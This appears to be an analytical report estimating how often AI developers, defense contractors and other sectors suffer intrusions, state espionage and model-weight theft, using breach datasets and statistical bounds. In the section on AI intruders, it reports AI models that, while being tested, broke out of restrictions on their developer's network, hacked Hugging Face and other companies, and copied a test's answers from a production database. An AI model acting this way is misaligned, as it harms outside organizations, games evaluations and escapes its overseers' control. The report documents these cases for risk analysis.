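GAO's figures come closest to a count of intrusions. GAO estimated that 36% of the mandatory reports described a successful compromise, 9% described a failed attempt, and 55% had an unknown outcome. Of 1,500 reports, that makes about 540 known compromises, or about 1,365 if every unknown case was also a compromise.

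To get a rate, we also need the number of firms subject to the clause. If there were 10,000, the reports would imply between 0.009 and 0.022 successful compromises per firm-year from September 2015 to the end of 2021. That rate includes ordinary crime, yet it is less than a tenth of the Senate inquiry's rate for state intrusions alone. Many contractors are small and may interest spies less than the transport firms did. Many intrusions also probably went unreported, because nobody noticed them or the firm stayed silent.

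US agencies have to estimate how much work their forms will cause, and the Department of Defense's estimates are easy to mistake for counts of reports received. The department's *DoD's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Activities Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) forecast that 8,500 respondents would send five reports each, or 42,500 a year, more than 40 times the number GAO found. A forecast from January 2026, summarised in PRIA's *DoD Demands Cyber Incident Reports* (2026), gives 1,971 respondents and about 16,223 responses a year. It covers several contract provisions, including one that requires bidders to say whether they plan to use cloud computing, which means many of the responses are unrelated to any incident.

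Since GAO's audit, the Cyber Crime Center has published percentages and figures on its own output, but not the total number of incidents. Smithers' *Third Quarter 2025 DCISE Findings*, a summary of one of the center's bulletins, says that 5% of mandatory reports from July to September 2025 involved ransomware. That is a share of incidents, so it doesn't show how often contractors are hit by ransomware. DefenseScoop's *DOD Cyber Crime Center official warns industry about AI-boosted cyberattack ‘kill chain’* (2026) reports Kalka's view that attacks are growing in number and sophistication, probably in part because of AI. He gave no figures that would let an analyst adjust the old rate.

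### How far AI developers resemble contractors

Contractors have to meet a government security standard. A bidder that wants to depart from it must explain in writing why a control doesn't apply or what it will do instead. DCSA also inspects cleared facilities and aims to visit each one every 12 to 18 months. In fiscal year 2025, there were more than 12,500 facilities and DCSA carried out about 4,600 reviews, or one per facility every 2.7 years on average.

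The government also helps to defend contractors. More than 1,300 companies share information about threats through Kalka's office, and a system there analyzes logs from over 350 of their firewalls and blocks 46,000 threats a month. Only companies that handle sensitive information for a defense contract can join. An AI developer without this help might be easier to break into than a contractor of the same size, but it may also spend far more on security than the typical contractor. The contractors' breach rate could therefore be too low or too high for AI developers.

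A clearer difference is that contractors keep classified information on separate systems, of which DCSA oversees about 5,500. The intrusions in the Senate inquiry were mostly into ordinary business networks, and the mandatory incident reports cover unclassified systems, so the contractor rate measures break-ins to the less protected part of a firm. An AI developer that sells access to its model can't isolate the weights, its most valuable secrets, in the same way, because they have to run on servers that customers can reach over the internet. The contractor rate of 0.25 can therefore be used to estimate how often attackers get into a developer's network, but not how often they steal weights.

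Some AI developers are now also defense contractors. In June and July 2025, the Department of Defense announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These agreements give foreign governments another reason to break into the developers' systems. They may also require the developers to report breaches, depending on the type of agreement. OpenAI's was an "other transaction agreement", which doesn't automatically include the standard procurement clauses.

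Even the standard clause might not cover a theft of model weights. It applies to systems that hold defense information and to operationally critical support. If a developer keeps its military work on separate servers, a state could copy a commercial model from the rest of the network without triggering the clause. Similarly, the airlines in the Senate inquiry never had to report intrusions into networks that held no military data.

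## Count the incidents at AI developers themselves

AI developers themselves are the most relevant reference class, but their record is too short to give a reliable rate of state intrusions. The five leading developers have only about 20 firm-years between them since the start of 2023. No public report confirms a state intrusion or a theft of model weights at any of them in that time, but developers do not always disclose such events.

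### Which firms and which years count

As with chip makers, the analyst has to choose the list of firms before looking for incidents. We count incidents from January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, to early December 2026, and round this period to four years.

The narrow list has five developers whose models have been among the most capable in that period: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI unit and xAI. For Google and Meta, only incidents that affect the AI unit count. The broad list adds Amazon, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral and Moonshot AI. It counts incidents in any part of the ten companies, including those outside Google's and Microsoft's AI units.

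Over four years, the narrow rule gives 20 firm-years and the broad one gives 40. The exact totals are slightly lower because DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and xAI all started during 2023. Other lists are defensible too. For example, the 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 would give 48 firm-years.

We count an incident if outsiders got into a developer's systems without permission. We separately count break-ins at suppliers that held a developer's models or research, since an intruder can steal them there too.

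Without such rules, the totals can vary widely. Rankiteo, a site that scores companies on cyber risk, lists 94 incidents at OpenAI alone. VentureBeat (2026) counted four incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 50 days. Only one, the theft of credentials from OpenAI, was a break-in at a developer. The others were a flaw that an outside researcher found in an OpenAI product, a packaging mistake by Anthropic and a break-in at a supplier. Three companies accumulate 0.41 firm-years in 50 days, so counting all four incidents would give a rate of almost ten per firm-year. That rate is high partly because VentureBeat chose a period that contained the incidents.

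### The known break-ins

In early 2023 someone got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. The intruder took details of the technology's design, but apparently no training data, algorithms or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023. The New York Times made it public in July 2024.

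OpenAI thought the intruder was an individual without government ties, so we code the case as non-state. If OpenAI was wrong, the narrow list has one state intrusion in 20 firm-years, or 0.05 per firm-year, instead of none.

The clearest state intrusion on the broad list is at Microsoft. The company disclosed in January 2024 that a Russian state group had been reading the email of some employees, including senior leaders, since late November. In March it added that the group had since accessed some source code and internal systems. Microsoft said the hackers were at first looking for information about themselves, and AI doesn't seem to have been their target. The incident therefore counts only if the reference class includes all of Microsoft rather than just its AI operations.

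The other five cases are from 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reported on 2 April that Mercor, a supplier of training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, had confirmed a major breach. Mercor also worked for Meta. VentureBeat reports that Mercor lost four terabytes of data, including material on Meta's training methods, and that Meta froze the partnership.

Later that month, Anthropic began investigating a report that outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model restricted to selected users. A small group from a private Discord chat had gained access through a vendor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model. The Next Web reports that the group had used it regularly since then and proved this to Bloomberg with a live demonstration. The public learned of the access two weeks after the announcement. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed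 Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. The group could use the model, but nothing suggests that it copied the weights. One member worked for an outside contractor (Fortune, 2026), which makes this partly an insider case.

In May, malicious software spread through a widely used code library and reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories, and that the company found no evidence of harm to its intellectual property. The same campaign hit Mistral. The criminal group TeamPCP offered about 450 of Mistral's repositories for sale at around $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral confirmed a breach but said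 its core systems and user data were unaffected.

The two accounts of the Mistral theft differ on what the hackers took. TechRadar describes source code used for training and other tasks, while the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that they also took training data. We record the theft as source code only.

TeamPCP also claimed responsibility for a theft from about 3,800 internal repositories at GitHub (ThaiCERT, *GitHub Confirms Data Breach Caused by Malicious VS Code Extension*, 2026). Microsoft owns GitHub, so this is another case that only the broad rule includes.

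| Case | Actor | Motive | What the intruders reached | Time until public | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Apparently a lone individual | Unknown | Staff discussions of technology | More than a year | Both |
| Microsoft's email, 2023–2024 | Russian state group | Espionage | Email, then some source code | About two months | Broad |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Criminals | Probably financial | Material on Meta's training methods | About a week | Both, as a supplier |
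| Mythos, April 2026 | Members of a private chat | Curiosity about unreleased models | Use of a restricted model | Two weeks | Both, as a supplier |
| OpenAI's devices, May 2026 | Criminals | Probably financial | Credentials | Two days | Both |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Criminals | Financial | Source code | Days | Broad |
| GitHub, May 2026 | Criminals | Probably financial | Internal repositories | Unclear | Broad |

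The narrow list has two break-ins at developers themselves, or 0.10 per firm-year, and four (0.20) if we include suppliers. The broad list has five (0.125), or seven (0.175) with suppliers. The broad totals are minimums, because a full count would require searching the full incident histories of companies as large as Amazon and Google.

The rate of state intrusions depends entirely on Microsoft. It is zero under the narrow rule and 0.025 per firm-year under the broad one. The broad rate would double to 0.05 if we added a 2023 case in which a Chinese group read the email of about 25 organisations through Microsoft's cloud service. The victims were mostly Microsoft's customers, so it is debatable whether the case counts as an intrusion at Microsoft.

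As with Chimera and the chip firms, one group had a large effect on the record. TeamPCP's attacks led to four of the seven cases, including Mercor's, all within about two months. None of the seven began in 2024 or 2025. The narrow list has one break-in in 15 firm-years through the end of 2025. The rate from 2026 onward is three times as high, or nine times as high if suppliers are included.

The intruders' behavior also affects which cases we know about. TeamPCP advertised what it had stolen from Mistral because it wanted a buyer, and the Mythos group gave a journalist a demonstration, whereas spies have no reason to do either.

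### Cases to leave out

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. No attacker was involved, so this wasn't an intrusion. Verizon's DBIR also covers accidents, so it could count this one as a breach. An analyst who compares this record with the DBIR's figures should first remove accidents from those figures.

Break-ins by security researchers are harder to classify. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and then reached the company's private code. They started on 23 July, the story became public on 18 September, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. We exclude this incident because the researchers were testing OpenAI's security and told the company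 what they found. But it shows that a small team could get that far, so it is relevant to the probability that an attempt succeeds.

We also leave out insider theft, as we did for chip firms. For example, we don't count OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who had reportedly shared internal information with an outside group that evaluates AI. Rankiteo lists this as a breach, but the reported sharing didn't involve a break-in.

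Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, isn't an intrusion either. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) covers a warning from three American agencies that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models. The article calls distillation an "attack", so a keyword search for attacks on AI developers would find it. But a company can collect a model's outputs by using the model as a customer would, without entering the developer's network or copying the weights. Distillation may still cost the developer a lot, so an estimate of total losses should include it separately.

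Warnings about spying also add nothing to the count. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that foreign spies were targeting American AI developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*), but their testimony is evidence of attempts, not of successful break-ins.

### When the intruder is another developer's model

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Willison (2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including an unreleased one, had carried out the breach. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, and the models had copied the solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database.

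None of the usual motives fits. The break-in wasn't for money, and no government or company had sent the models to spy. Yet someone classifying the incident could stretch some definitions of espionage, such as the one in the University of Maryland's database, to cover it, because the models took confidential information from another company. That would raise the share of incidents counted as espionage and make OpenAI look like a corporate spy, although nobody there had wanted the break-in. It is better to add a new type of actor, an AI system acting outside its operator's control, and to record that there was no human motive.

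The correct code for the incident also changed within a week. On 17 July, a careful coder would have recorded both the actor and the motive as unknown, and Verizon's method would have left the case out of its breakdown of motives. By 22 July, the coder could have named the company responsible. Hugging Face itself waited about ten days after the break-in for OpenAI to tell it, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026). A dataset should therefore record when someone last checked each code.

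We also have to decide how many intrusions to count. OpenAI later found that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the same incident. Reuters reported that the agent had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, which may be one of those four. The total is between one and six, depending on whether we count tests, companies or accounts. They all come from a single independent event, like APT10's intrusions.

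The models also got around restrictions inside OpenAI's own research network on their way to the internet. We don't count this as an intrusion at OpenAI because no outsider was involved, and the closest comparison is an employee who exceeds their permissions.

Hugging Face isn't on either of our lists because its main business is hosting other developers' models, not training the most capable ones. Adding it to the narrow list would add four firm-years and one break-in, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.125 break-ins per firm-year. The change is small, but the fixed list is meant to prevent us from adding companies because their breaches made the news. A similar break-in at a listed developer would count toward the rate of all intrusions but not the rate of state intrusions.

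### What zero thefts of model weights can establish

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This still appears to be true a year later. The cases from 2026 exposed code, credentials, training material and the use of a restricted model, but no developer has confirmed that intruders took its weights. The 5 December article *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes weight theft as something hackers could do and mentions no case of it.

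Weights have also leaked without an intrusion, apparently through people who had received them legitimately. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of Mistral's models.

Zero thefts don't imply a rate of zero. They do limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If thefts are independent and happen at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T firm-years is e^(−rT). We can look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

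e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of about 3 divided by T when there are no events in T firm-years. For 40 firm-years, the limit is 3/40, or 0.075 thefts per firm-year. If the true rate were any higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a theft in those 40 firm-years. The probability that the true rate is below 0.075 also depends on what we believed before looking at the record, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

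The calculation assumes that every theft would have become known. If only a fraction d becomes known, known thefts happen at a rate of d × r, and the limit rises to 3/(d × T). If 10% of thefts become known, 40 firm-years give a limit of 3/(0.1 × 40), or 0.75 thefts per firm-year.

| Share of thefts that become known | Upper limit, 20 firm-years | Upper limit, 40 firm-years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
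| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

At 0.075 thefts per firm-year, a developer has a 7% chance of having its weights stolen at least once in a year. At 0.75, the chance is 53%, and the ten companies on the broad list would have suffered about 30 thefts in four years. If only 10% of thefts become known, the clean record can't rule out 30 secret thefts. Few people believe there have been that many, but any confidence that there were fewer has to come from other evidence.

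#### How many thefts would become known

A theft becomes known only if the developer notices it and the public hears about it. If developers noticed half of all thefts and a fifth of those became public, d would be 10%. (Military contractors reported the same fraction of state intrusions to their customer, though that doesn't tell us the fraction for weight theft.)

Some evidence on the first step, noticing a breach, comes from AI systems that broke into other companies by accident. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* describes three victims, two of which learned of the break-in only when Anthropic told them. Hugging Face did notice its intruder, but that intrusion was conspicuous. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. So at least two of these four victims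 missed a break-in, and a state attacker wouldn't have told them. A developer that watches for the large transfers needed to steal weights may do better.

The 2023 forum case shows that a developer can notice an intrusion and say nothing in public for more than a year. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, KQED noted that no law in force required companies to disclose such events publicly, and warned that silence from other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, didn't mean that nothing similar had happened to them. Meta and Google have since confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

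Mehta reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, so their defenses give little reason to think that few thefts took place. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and industrial spies, but not the standard operations of leading states.

#### Comparing the record with other estimates

Finding no known thefts in 40 firm-years is consistent with most of the rates an analyst might propose. The poll of workshop participants in Dean's forecast implied at least 0.017 thefts per firm-year. At that rate, we would expect 0.68 thefts in 40 firm-years and have a 51% chance of seeing none, even if every theft became known.

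The record is more informative about high rates of state intrusion. Defense contractors had about 0.25 intrusions per firm-year, and at that rate the narrow list's 20 firm-years would include about five. If all five became known, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%, so either developers have a lower rate than those contractors or some of their intrusions remain secret. If each intrusion had only a 10% chance of becoming known, the chance of seeing none would be 61%, and the record would be no reason to reject the contractors' rate.

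Slow disclosure weakens the evidence further. If a theft of weights took as long to become public as the NXP break-in, even one from January 2023 would still be secret. With a delay of two years, only thefts from 2023 and 2024 would be public by now. The broad list would then have about 20 useful firm-years, and its upper limit would double to 0.15.

The limit also describes the average rate over the past four years. Models have become more valuable since 2023 and attackers' tools have improved, so next year's rate could be higher than the limit even if the calculation is right. Lowering the limit to 0.01 thefts per firm-year would take 300 firm-years without a theft. Ten developers would need 30 years to accumulate them, even if every theft were detected.

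## Check whether an espionage share can serve as a lower bound

A recorded espionage share is a lower bound on the true share only if espionage is no more likely to enter the dataset than other breaches. That often seems reasonable, but it can fail in a particular dataset, and the share itself doesn't show when it has. Even if the share is a lower bound, multiplying it by a sector's incident probability doesn't give a lower bound on the yearly rate of espionage. Dividing the number of confirmed espionage breaches by the total number of firms at risk does, though that bound is usually very low.

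### Why the share looks like a safe floor

Spies try to stay hidden, so datasets should miss a larger fraction of their breaches than of other attackers', which would make the recorded espionage share too low. An analyst could then write "at least 16%" for the information sector without knowing how much spying goes unrecorded.

There is good evidence that spying is harder to notice than crime. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the security company in 2025. Skilled espionage groups focused on staying in networks undetected, for example by using devices that victims don't monitor. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, have to contact their victims to get paid. According to Mandiant, the attackers told the victim about the break-in in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases.

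Intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before discovery, but 122 days in espionage cases, according to The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks*. The true figure for espionage is probably higher, because these figures exclude intrusions that were never discovered.

Late discovery can also keep a breach out of an annual study. The 2026 DBIR covers breaches up to 31 October 2025. A spy who broke in that day and went unnoticed for 122 days would have been discovered in early March 2026, perhaps too late to be included in that edition.

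### How recording changes the share

Suppose a sector suffers N breaches in a year and spies carry out a fraction s of them. Let e be the recording probability for an espionage breach and c the recording probability for any other breach. On average, the dataset will contain N·s·e espionage breaches and N·(1 − s)·c others. N cancels out, which leaves

observed share = s·e / (s·e + (1 − s)·c).

If s is 30%, e is 0.1 and c is 0.5, the observed share is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.35), or about 8%. This is a lower bound, but far below the true share. If we swap the two recording probabilities, the observed share is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.07), or about 68%, which is more than twice the true share.

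The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of espionage breaches for each breach of another kind:

observed odds = true odds × e/c.

Whether a dataset gives the right espionage share depends only on the ratio between its probability of recording an espionage breach and its probability of recording any other breach. A dataset that captures 3% of each kind gives the right share. One that captures 90% of espionage breaches but 45% of others gives a share that is too high, even though it is far more complete.

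The table works backwards from three of Verizon's published shares to the true share under different ratios.

| How often espionage enters the data, relative to other breaches (e/c) | Information, 2026: 16% observed | Information, 2025: 36% observed | Utilities, 2026: 71% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth as often | 49% | 74% | 92% |
| Half as often | 28% | 53% | 83% |
| Equally often | 16% | 36% | 71% |
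| Twice as often | 9% | 22% | 55% |
| Five times as often | 4% | 10% | 33% |

The information sector's espionage share fell from 36% to 16% in a year, which casts doubt on whether both figures are lower bounds. If they are, and the true share didn't change, then the true share was at least 36% and e/c fell by about two-thirds. A change in which organizations send data to Verizon could cause such a fall, but it could also push e/c above 1, which would make the reported share an upper bound.

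#### Hard to detect but likely to be recorded

The argument for a floor rests on detection, but the recording probability also depends on coding and entry. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of breach | Chance of detection | Chance of correct coding | Chance of entry | Recording probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 30% | 80% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Other | 90% | 90% | 5% | 4.1% |

Victims here detect espionage a third as often as other breaches, yet espionage is more than twice as likely as other breaches to end up in the data. A true espionage share of 10% would therefore appear as 21%.

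Such a gap at the last step is possible because a small firm that cleans up after a theft may tell nobody outside the company, while a security company that tracks a state hacking group may give Verizon a list of every victim it knows. A low reporting rate for spying doesn't show that other intrusions are reported more often. Military contractors told US Transportation Command about two of 20 state intrusions, but those were the only reports they sent it, so they can't have reported a higher fraction of other intrusions.

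Regional figures also suggest that the espionage share depends partly on who contributes data. In the 2026 edition, Verizon found an espionage motive in 3% of breaches in Northern America, 11% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 27% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 36% in Asia and the Pacific. Verizon attributes part of the high Asian figure to its contributors there and part to regional politics. An American software company is in a region with a 3% share and a sector with a 16% share, so an analyst who used either figure as a lower bound would have to explain the choice.

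### The utilities sector

Utilities (NAICS 22), such as electricity and water companies, show how hard a high share can be to interpret. Espionage was a motive in 66% of the sector's breaches in Verizon's 2025 edition and 71% in the 2026 edition. The counts below assume that Verizon knew the motive for every breach.

| Edition | Breaches | Espionage motive | Financial motive | Implied espionage breaches | Implied breaches without a financial motive |
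|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 213 | 66% | 70% | 141 | 64 |
| 2026 | 597 | 71% | 36% | 424 | 382 |

The espionage share hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions, but the mix of breaches changed considerably. The minimum share of breaches with both an espionage and a financial motive fell from 36% to 7%. Breaches without a financial motive, nearly all of which must be pure espionage, rose sixfold.

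Spies may really have broken into six times as many utilities, or Verizon may have received a large batch of records about a few campaigns. Verizon didn't know the victim's size for 533 of the 597 breaches (89%), compared with 66% across all sectors. We would expect this if many records came from lists of a campaign's victims that didn't include the number of employees.

Some of the high share is probably genuine. In the 2026 edition of the Verizon data, intruders took secrets in 68% of the sector's breaches. A foreign government might also want access to a power or water network to disrupt it in a war. The sector also seems to suffer relatively little crime, which raises the espionage share even if the dataset captures both kinds of breach equally well.

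Verizon's data would show a 71% espionage share if the true share were 50% and the data captured espionage breaches 2.4 times as readily as other breaches, or if the true share were 30% and that ratio were 5.7. We can't rule out either case, so 71% is not a safe lower bound on the espionage share for utilities.

Some breaches in this sector may also be miscoded as espionage. Verizon describes attackers taking over outdated cellular routers at utilities and mining companies and using them to relay attacks on other targets. A spy who does this has broken into the company without wanting anything from it. Verizon's coding system treats such cases separately, but a contributor who knew only that a state group had been in the network might record the motive as espionage.

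### Partial identification

The economist Charles Manski helped develop partial identification, a formal way of drawing conclusions from incomplete data. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he calls a quantity partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow the range of logically possible values but don't reduce it to a single value.

His basic method for missing data assumes nothing about the missing cases. For espionage, we first suppose that none of the breaches with an unknown motive were espionage, and then that all of them were:

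lower limit = share among known cases × fraction known

upper limit = lower limit + fraction unknown

The 2026 DBIR gives motives for 18,175 of its 22,625 recorded breaches, and 13% of those 18,175 involved espionage. If none of the other 4,450 involved espionage, the share of all recorded breaches is 10.4%. If all of them did, it is 30.1%. The published 13% is therefore not a lower bound even for the breaches Verizon recorded.

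Verizon classes 8% of the breaches, or about 1,800, as miscellaneous errors, which can't be espionage. If we assume that all of these are among the 4,450, the upper limit falls to about 22% and the lower limit stays the same.

#### Breaches outside the dataset

The same method gives a much wider range once we include breaches that never entered a dataset. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, and that this sample is biased by revenue, industry and type of incident. Suppose a dataset contained 3% of a sector's breaches and 16% of those were espionage. Without further assumptions, the sector's true share could be anything from 0.5% to 97.5%.

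Epidemiologists had a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been tested. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) found that, in each of three places, the data alone put the infection rate within a range more than 98 percentage points wide. The paper then assumed that infection was more common among tested people than untested people, because of the criteria for getting a test. This lowered the upper limit but did not raise the lower one, since it was still possible that no untested person was infected.

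Using the espionage share as a lower bound requires the opposite assumption, that espionage is at least as common among unrecorded breaches as among recorded ones, or equivalently that e is no larger than c. This assumption raises the lower bound from 0.5% to 16%, so it accounts for almost all of the bound. If the dataset's compilers had sought out espionage, as doctors sought out likely COVID-19 cases, the pandemic paper's assumption would fit better and 16% would be an upper bound.

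Using the observed share as a direct estimate also requires assuming that e equals c. Statisticians call data that meet this assumption "missing at random". Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible unless the data come from an ideal randomised experiment.

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't correct for missed espionage. The number of breaches in Verizon's dataset rose from 12,195 in the 2025 edition to 22,625 in the 2026 edition, and Verizon puts the largest sampling error for breaches at 0.9 percentage points. But this margin would shrink with more data even if the dataset kept missing nine out of ten espionage breaches.

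#### Choosing an intermediate assumption

Critics object that such wide ranges are useless. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but later played it down because the possible errors it gave were too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the data establish, and that researchers can then add assumptions and show what each one contributes. He also warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

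Criminologists have used this approach for crimes that victims don't always report. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a burglary is reported to the police, and uses them to calculate a range of burglary rates. A reviewer thought the limits were too narrow, and the paper calls for criminologists to agree on better ones.

An analyst could do the same for espionage by setting limits on e/c. If an espionage breach is between a fifth as likely and twice as likely to enter the data as any other breach, an observed share of 16% implies a true share between 9% and 49%. An analyst who is sure that e/c can't exceed 1 can raise the lower limit to 16%, but should state that assumption next to the figure.

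### Multiplying an incident probability by a share

A common shortcut for estimating espionage risk is to multiply a sector's incident probability by its espionage share. The Cyentia Institute puts the incident probability for a typical information firm at 8.4% a year. Multiplying that by Verizon's 2025 espionage share of 36% gives about 3.0% a year, and using the 2026 share of 16% gives about 1.3%. An analyst who treats the share as a floor might treat the lower product as one too.

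Multiplying the 8.4% by an espionage share would give a lower bound only if both numbers were lower bounds. The 8.4% is an upper estimate, because Cyentia counts only firms with an incident on record. In the earlier example with 10,000 firms, dividing by all of them reduced 8.4% to 1.7%. This would reduce the two products to 0.6% and 0.3%.

The first factor also covers incidents that aren't breaches. In Verizon's data, 49% of the information sector's incidents were breaches in the 2025 edition and 65% in the 2026 edition. If the same shares applied to Cyentia's incidents, the original products would be 1.5% and 0.9%.

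The two factors also come from different samples. Cyentia relies mainly on public records, while Verizon also gets cases from investigators, police forces and insurers. Suppose Cyentia had 84 incidents on file for 1,000 firms and spies were behind only two of them. Multiplying the 84 by Verizon's 16% would give about 13 espionage incidents instead of two, even if each dataset were accurate about its own cases.

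This suggests that the products are too high, but unrecorded espionage could still make them too low. For example, spies might break into 20 firms a year in one sector of 10,000 firms, and 800 a year in another sector of the same size, where almost nobody notices. Both sectors could have a published incident probability of 8.4% and a published espionage share of 36%. Multiplying these gives 3.0% for each sector, which is 15 times the true rate of 0.2% in the first and less than half the true rate of 8% in the second.

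Comparisons between real sectors are just as unstable. Cyentia's probability for utilities is 4.5%, so with the 2025 share the shortcut gives about 3.0%, the same as for information firms. With the 2026 shares, it gives 3.2% for utilities and 1.3% for information firms. The estimated risk for utilities relative to information firms more than doubles, although the incident probabilities are unchanged.

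### A floor based on a count

Dividing confirmed espionage breaches by all the firms at risk gives a defensible lower bound on the rate of espionage breaches. If the true rate is r espionage breaches per firm-year and e is the share of them that are recorded, the recorded rate is, on average, r × e. Since e can't be greater than 1, the average recorded rate can't be greater than the true rate.

This formula doesn't include c, the probability that other breaches are recorded, so the result doesn't depend on whether breaches by spies are easier or harder to record than breaches by criminals. A wave of ransomware also doesn't lower the result, although one did lower the espionage share in manufacturing.

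The floor depends on two conditions: the attributions must be right and the count of firms must be complete.

#### Correct attributions

Suppose a dataset labels 12 breaches in 1,000 firm-years as espionage, but criminals were behind three of them. The lower bound is then 0.009 per firm-year, not 0.012. An analyst can guard against such mislabeling by counting only cases with strong evidence of espionage, which lowers the bound but makes it less likely to be too high.

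Wrong attributions distort a share more, because there are usually many more criminal breaches than espionage breaches to misclassify. Suppose 50 of a sector's 1,000 breaches are espionage, and a dataset includes 30% of those and 50% of the rest. It contains 15 espionage breaches and 475 others. If coders wrongly label 5% of the others as espionage, the observed share is about 39/490, or 8%. The true share is 5%, so the observed share isn't a lower bound even though the dataset underrepresents espionage.

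To get a lower bound on *state* intrusions, the analyst also has to exclude other kinds of espionage. Verizon's espionage motive includes employees who take their employer's data to a competitor. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 27% of breaches in the 2026 edition had an espionage motive, but only 23% involved state-linked attackers. Some of the espionage was probably not done for a state, although missing records could also explain the gap.

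#### A complete count of firms

If the list of firms at risk is incomplete, the calculated rate will be too high. Verizon's data cover victims in 145 countries, so an analyst can't divide the worldwide total by the number of American firms.

For example, Verizon's 2026 data imply at most 176 espionage breaches in the information sector. If there are a million information firms in the world, that gives a floor of 0.00018 breaches per firm-year, or one breach a year for every 5,700 firms. The shortcut's 1.3% is about 76 times as high. If Verizon knew the motive for only 600 of the sector's breaches, the count would be 96 and the floor would be about 0.0001. An analyst who wants a safe floor should use the lower count.

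The recorded rate is a lower bound on how often these firms were breached that year, but the long-run rate could be lower if the year was unlucky. With 12 breaches in 1,000 firm-years, the 95% lower limit on the long-run rate is about 0.007 if the breaches are independent. The single intrusion among the 20 leading chip firms gives a recorded rate of 0.005 but a lower limit of 0.0003.

#### Combining records of the same firms

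Several incomplete records can each provide a valid lower bound. For the military transport contractors in the Senate inquiry, the customer's files gave 0.025 state intrusions per firm-year, the FBI's records gave 0.11, and the combined search gave at least 0.18 after allowing for double counting. If the attributions are right, all three are lower bounds for roughly the same firms in the same year, so the highest is the most informative.

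This is a simple case of what Manski calls an intersection bound. In his example, data on the patients of three doctors limit the chance of survival to 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. An analyst can combine the floors for contractors and chip firms in this way only by assuming that both groups have the same rate.

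### From the sector's average to an AI developer

A lower bound on a sector's average isn't necessarily a lower bound for each firm in it. To apply it to an AI developer, we have to assume that spies succeed against the developer at least as often as they do against the average firm in the sector. That depends on both how often they try and how well the developer defends itself.

For example, suppose the average firm faces 0.1 attempts a year and each has a 10% chance of success, which gives 0.01 successes a year. If a developer faces two attempts a year, the assumption holds as long as each has at least a 0.5% chance of success, one-twentieth of the average firm's figure.

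The main argument for the assumption is that most firms in a sector hold little that a foreign government wants. Spies may never try to break into a small publisher, whereas former officials have told Congress that spies are targeting AI developers. A developer would need exceptional defenses to have a lower rate than a group in which most firms attract no spies.

However, strong defenses may have a large effect. Cyentia speculates that large security budgets and regulation may partly explain why incidents have become less likely at the largest companies. It also thinks big budgets may help explain the fall in the financial sector's incident rate.

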